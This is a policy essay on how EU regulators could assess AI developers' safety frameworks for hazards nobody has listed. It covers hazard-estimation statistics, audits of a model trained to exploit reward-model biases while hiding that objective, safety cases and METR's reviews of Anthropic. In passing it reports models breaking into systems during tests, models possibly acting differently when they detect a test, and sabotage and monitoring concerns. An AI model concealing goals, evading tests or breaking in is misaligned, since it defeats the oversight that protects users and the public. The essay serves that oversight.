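The most unusual harms are the least likely to appear in any such record. Hugging Face noticed intruders in its systems within days. But if a model's predictions about illness led insurers to turn people away, each person would receive an ordinary refusal, and perhaps nobody would trace the refusals to the model.

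Three incidents are too few in any case to show how often the lists fail. Even if 60 percent of serious incidents involved unlisted hazards, three picked at random would all involve listed hazards about 6 percent of the time (0.4^3). With 80 incidents, the number of losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI, if the unlisted share were only 4 percent, all 80 would involve listed hazards about 4 percent of the time (0.96^80). Eighty independent cases could therefore be enough to estimate quite precisely how often lists fail, provided that they were not all selected from the same kind of test.

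Companies may already hold enough records to count how many past harms their frameworks listed. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Researchers could then compare each incident with the framework in force on the day it happened. They would have to decide what each listed category includes before looking at the incidents, because "cyber offence" can be stretched to cover nearly anything an agent does on somebody else's computer.

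## How a regulator could judge a framework without precedents or agreed tests

A regulator reviewing a framework can assess how well the developer searches for hazards and how much the developer's reassuring results prove, even though the regulator cannot test a model for a hazard that nobody has named.

Regulators have no settled standard to apply. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address systems built for a narrow task. The EU's Code gives the AI Office a partial substitute, because signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The AI Office's glossary for the Code defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond the practices that developers already accept. The Office may therefore be able to show that better methods exist and that the developer did not use them, instead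 of proving that the framework would fail. If all developers searched badly, that would not lower the standard, because published research counts too. A developer might reply that a method from a research paper is not yet practical for a commercial release, and it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

### Estimating what a search missed

A regulator could estimate the number of hazards with a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates how much of the population the first catch covered. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs adapted the method to estimate the number of faults in software designs.

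The regulator would give two teams the same model, documents and amount of time, and forbid them to talk to each other. Each team would list the hazards it found, and a third person would decide which entries match. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the hazards that exist, its 20 hazards imply a total of 30:

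estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ shared entries = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Between them, the teams found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so they probably missed about 5. The developer should therefore search again, although the formula cannot identify which hazards were missed.

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, so that a hazard on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other's. Real teams share blind spots, and some hazards are obvious to everybody. Suppose there are really 50 hazards, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the 15 obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of the 35 obscure ones.

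| | Obvious hazards | Obscure hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards that exist | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Average number each team finds | 13.5 | 3.5 | 17 |
| Average number both teams find | 12.15 | 0.35 | 12.5 |

With these averages, the formula gives 17 × 17 ÷ 12.5, or about 23 hazards. The teams have found 21.5 between them, so they appear to have missed only one or two when they have actually missed more than 28. A hazard that neither team could think of has no effect on the estimate. If both teams consist of security engineers, the bank run may be such a hazard.

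A regulator should therefore treat the result as a minimum, and choose teams with different backgrounds. The findings of bank supervisors and doctors would overlap less with those of security engineers, which raises the estimate. The estimate may then be too high, because each team will concentrate on its own field, but that only leads to more searching.

The third person must also judge whether differently worded entries describe the same hazard. One team may write "AI advisers cause bank runs" and the other "copies of a model all act alike". If this person decides that two of the ten shared entries are different hazards, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5 and the estimated number missed from 5 to more than 10. The regulator should appoint this person, because a developer that made the choice could influence the result.

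Anthropic has already searched twice for break-ins by Claude during cybersecurity tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR noticed some that the first search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

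The formula gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which suggests the searches missed no cases. But three shared cases are very few, and the searches were not independent, because Anthropic ran both and relied on AI for much of the reading. The four cases also exclude an incident that the UK's AISI reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. And Anthropic knew what it was looking for, which made these searches much easier than a search for unknown hazards.

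### Planting a problem for testers to find

A regulator can also evaluate the testers directly by having someone hide a problem in a model and seeing whether the testers find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

The researchers began by inventing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One invented bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on made-up documents about these biases, and then on examples of answers that exploited most of them. The model learned to tailor its answers to the supposed biases, including ones that appeared only in the documents, even when this made the answers worse for the user. The researchers also trained it not to disclose what it was doing.

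Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as a customer would, did not discover it.

This is encouraging for finding unlisted hazards, because the teams succeeded without knowing which hazard to test for. But one model and four teams are a small sample. The training data also contained documents describing the invented biases, which a team could find by searching, and an accidental hazard would leave no such documents.

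The AI Office can use this difference in access. Under the Code, evaluators get a model's internal activations and relevant training data only "as appropriate", so a developer might argue that an outside evaluator needs only chat access. The Office can then cite the fourth team as evidence against that argument.

AI systems can attempt the same puzzle, which would let a regulator repeat the test many times. In July 2025 another Anthropic team reported that an AI agent identified the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues, tests an investigating agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent. Success also varied greatly with how the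 researchers had planted the behaviour, and behaviours taught through made-up documents were easier to find than those taught through examples. The original 2025 experiment used such documents, so its three successes may overstate how well testers would do elsewhere.

In a framework review, the planted problem could be a capability. The developer could train a copy of its next model to predict illness from shopping records, tell only two or three employees, and give the copy to its usual testers. If the testers found seven of ten such planted capabilities, their detection rate would be 70 percent. If they also found 14 unexpected capabilities that nobody had planted, the likely total of unplanted ones would be 14 ÷ 0.7, or 20, leaving 6 undiscovered.

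That estimate holds only if the real surprises are as easy to find as the planted ones, and nobody can check this in advance. Somebody also had to think of every planted problem, so a good score does not prove that the testers would find something nobody has imagined. A bad score is more informative, because there is little reason to trust testers to find real surprises if they can't find a problem that a colleague designed for an exercise.

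### How much a clean result proves

Developers often support a release with tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million conversations a day. The developer would need three million clean trials to lower this upper limit to one in a million.

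The bound applies only to the conditions that the developer tested. Three thousand conversations about medicine without a failure do not establish a bound for a model with access to bank accounts. If the developer rewords 30 questions a hundred times each and the model answers every version of a question in the same way, there are effectively 30 independent trials, not 3,000, and the bound is 10 percent.

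For unlisted hazards, the larger difficulty is that failures are counted only if the people or programs checking the results recognise them. If they catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If they would not recognise a particular kind of failure, a report of no failures provides no evidence about that kind.

A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its analysis that this may be more common than the company believes. Under the Code, developers can support their results by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. An official without the expertise to run the test can still ask for that list of differences and compare it with the developer's plans for the model.

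Clean results on capabilities are becoming harder to obtain. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR could not set one, partly because the model solved some tasks that every public model it had evaluated had failed. Even if the model had failed all 38, its success rate on similar tasks could have been almost 8 percent.

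Ordinary use provides another kind of clean result. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. Millions of customers try things that no tester would think of, so for unlisted hazards this may be better evidence than a laboratory test. But it arrives only after release and covers only harms that somebody notices, so it would miss an insurer's quiet refusals.

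### Comparing a new model with an older one

If an older model has been in use for a year without serious harm, a developer can argue that a similar model is probably safe too. Appendix 2 of the Code sets out when a signatory may rely on this argument.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been released before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have been through the full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have judged the risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

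The new model then has to meet three conditions for each systemic risk:

- After searching for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The developer may ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
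- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

A model that passes needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

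The test of general ability is the most useful part for unforeseen capabilities, because a new model that is clearly more capable than the reference model can't use the exemption, even if nobody can name anything dangerous it might do. Most frontier releases should fail this test, so the exemption will mainly help smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

The comparison is weaker when the new model is better at something the tests do not measure. A model trained on millions of extra shopping records might score the same as its predecessor on every test but be able to predict illness, which its predecessor could not do. The third condition would cover this only if the developer recognised that the new training data mattered.

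The criteria for a reference model are also lenient. A model can qualify if it came out before July 2025 and nobody has good grounds to call it unsafe. For newer models, the Code requires the Office to have received the report, but not to have agreed with it.

Medical device regulation in the United States shows how such comparisons can fail. A company can sell many devices there by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached patients this way without a clinical trial, through a long chain of earlier devices that each differed slightly from the last. DePuy recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. The Code offers some protection against such chains, because a newer model can serve as a reference only after it has been through the full assessment, not just a comparison with an earlier model.

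### Making the developer argue the case

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to explain why the model is safe. A gap in the explanation is a reason to delay the release. Under a list of thresholds, by contrast, a model passes by default if no threshold applies to it.

In a safety case, the developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A good case also lists defeaters, which are findings that would make a claim false or unsupported. The reviewer looks for defeaters the developer missed and checks whether any have already occurred.

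A safety case does not have to name a hazard. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that manages people's savings. The safety case's main claim is that even if the model has a harmful ability nobody knows about, staff will notice and switch the model off before it does severe harm.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people can use the model at first | A cap of 10,000 customers, with average savings of €20,000 | A business customer resells access to a million people |
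| Staff would notice harmful behaviour within a day | Staff noticed 18 of 20 problems that an auditor had planted | Each customer's transactions look normal on their own |
| Staff can switch the model off within an hour | Monthly drills | The model does something irreversible before anyone notices |

The second claim fails in the bank run, because each withdrawal looks sensible by itself. But the cap stops the copies from withdrawing more than €200 million in total, whatever their reason. That would limit the damage even if neither the developer nor the reviewer had imagined a bank run. The argument would not work for a model that could help one customer make a virus, so the case needs more than a limit on the number of customers.

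Anthropic's *Risk Report* has a similar structure in its chapter on misalignment, which rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. This claim matters most for hazards that nobody has listed, but it gets only about two pages, compared with nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A reviewer could reasonably ask for more, including a statement of what would prove claim 7 wrong, such as an incident that fitted none of the company's pathways to harm.

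Safety cases can also go badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved. The long document reassured people who might otherwise have inspected the fuel pipes.

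In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders should focus on checking safety cases yet, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also make it harder for a company to hire a friendly evaluator, because everyone could see how the evaluator reached its verdict.

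Cotra is probably right about the science, and the argument for open investigation is even stronger for unlisted hazards, because an investigator who only checks a developer's claims won't study anything the developer left out. But a regulator may have to decide about a release within a month. Asking for a safety case at least forces the developer to write down its assumptions, and the regulator can then spend its limited time on the weakest one.

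### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best public record of outsiders judging a developer's argument is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

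This last criticism is serious, because a method that would give a reassuring answer whether the risk was high or low provides almost no evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. The developer's process produces a report of low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 80 percent of the time when it is high. Such a report lowers the reviewer's estimate only to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.855), or 8.6 percent. A regulator should therefore ask what report the process would have produced if the model had been dangerous, and one way to find out is to plant problems for it to detect.

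The review also shows why access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of its public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues still describe their work as "relatively lightweight", because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

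METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated an important field since its release.

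In November METR returned to the subject with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. According to a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could use that evidence, but readers cannot check METR's conclusions against it, so a regulator needs to see the unredacted material.

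In both May and October, METR's agreement depended heavily on what the models could not yet do. This reasoning covers some unlisted hazards, because a model that cannot carry out a long project without help cannot carry out a harmful one. The protection disappears as models improve, and it never applied to the bank run, which requires no exceptional ability. METR's reviews were also limited to hazards that Anthropic had chosen to write about. A regulator could also ask a reviewer which hazards the developer left out.

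### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office can demand documents and test models itself, but it has few people to do so. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers began in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two teams of five searching one model for hazards for a month would occupy more than a quarter of the unit, so the Office will probably have to rely on outsiders for most work of this kind.

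The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, explains that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to assess and mitigate that risk. This duty is not limited to the four specified risks, so the Office could also ask about hazards that a framework does not mention.

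The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These may become its best source on unlisted hazards. An engineer who sees a model predicting illness, or a bank that notices its AI advisers all giving the same advice, can report it without knowing which category it belongs to.

By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

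The question about changes comes closest to testing whether a framework is adequate. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer could block the software server that the agents had used as a message board. Or it could ask what else agents might do together that they can't do alone, and test for that. Blocking the server deals with one route, while the broader testing might reveal hazards that nobody has listed. The Office could learn a good deal about a framework from which response the developer chose.

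Several organisations and two members of the European Parliament want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they argue that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to check claims about computation and test results itself.

Verification is difficult even for a familiar hazard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that tests for biological risk are hard to compare between developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work, and a named response for each capability threshold. If results are hard to compare for biological weapons, which are among the hazards developers have studied most, the Office is unlikely to have comparable results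 for a hazard identified last month.

The Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that experts from 19 organisations discussed the Office's proposal in July. Scoring should help exclude evaluators who depend on the developer for money or management. It may be less suitable for unlisted hazards, because the Code requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the particular risk, and nobody has a track record in testing for, for example, bank runs caused by copies of one model. But the Code accepts equivalent experience in new fields, so the Office could admit a bank supervisor who has never evaluated an AI model.

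Embedded evaluation, in which an outside evaluator works inside the company for an extended period with roughly the access of an employee, could help more. The Office plans a workshop on this in January 2027, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about whether evaluators could widen the scope of their work partway through and who would settle disputes about scope. These details matter for unforeseen capabilities. If an evaluator hired to study cyber offence sees the supermarket test in which the model predicts illness, the evaluator may investigate it and tell the Office only if the contract allows it.

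None of these steps has yet produced a public judgement on whether a framework is adequate, even for listed hazards. The requests gather facts, the questions about incidents concern harms that have already happened, and the workshops are about who should evaluate models and on what terms. But the Office does not need an agreed test to start asking about unlisted hazards. Its next request could ask each developer when it last planted a problem for its own testers, what the problem was and whether they found it. If a developer has never done this, the Office could ask it why it trusts its testers to find problems.
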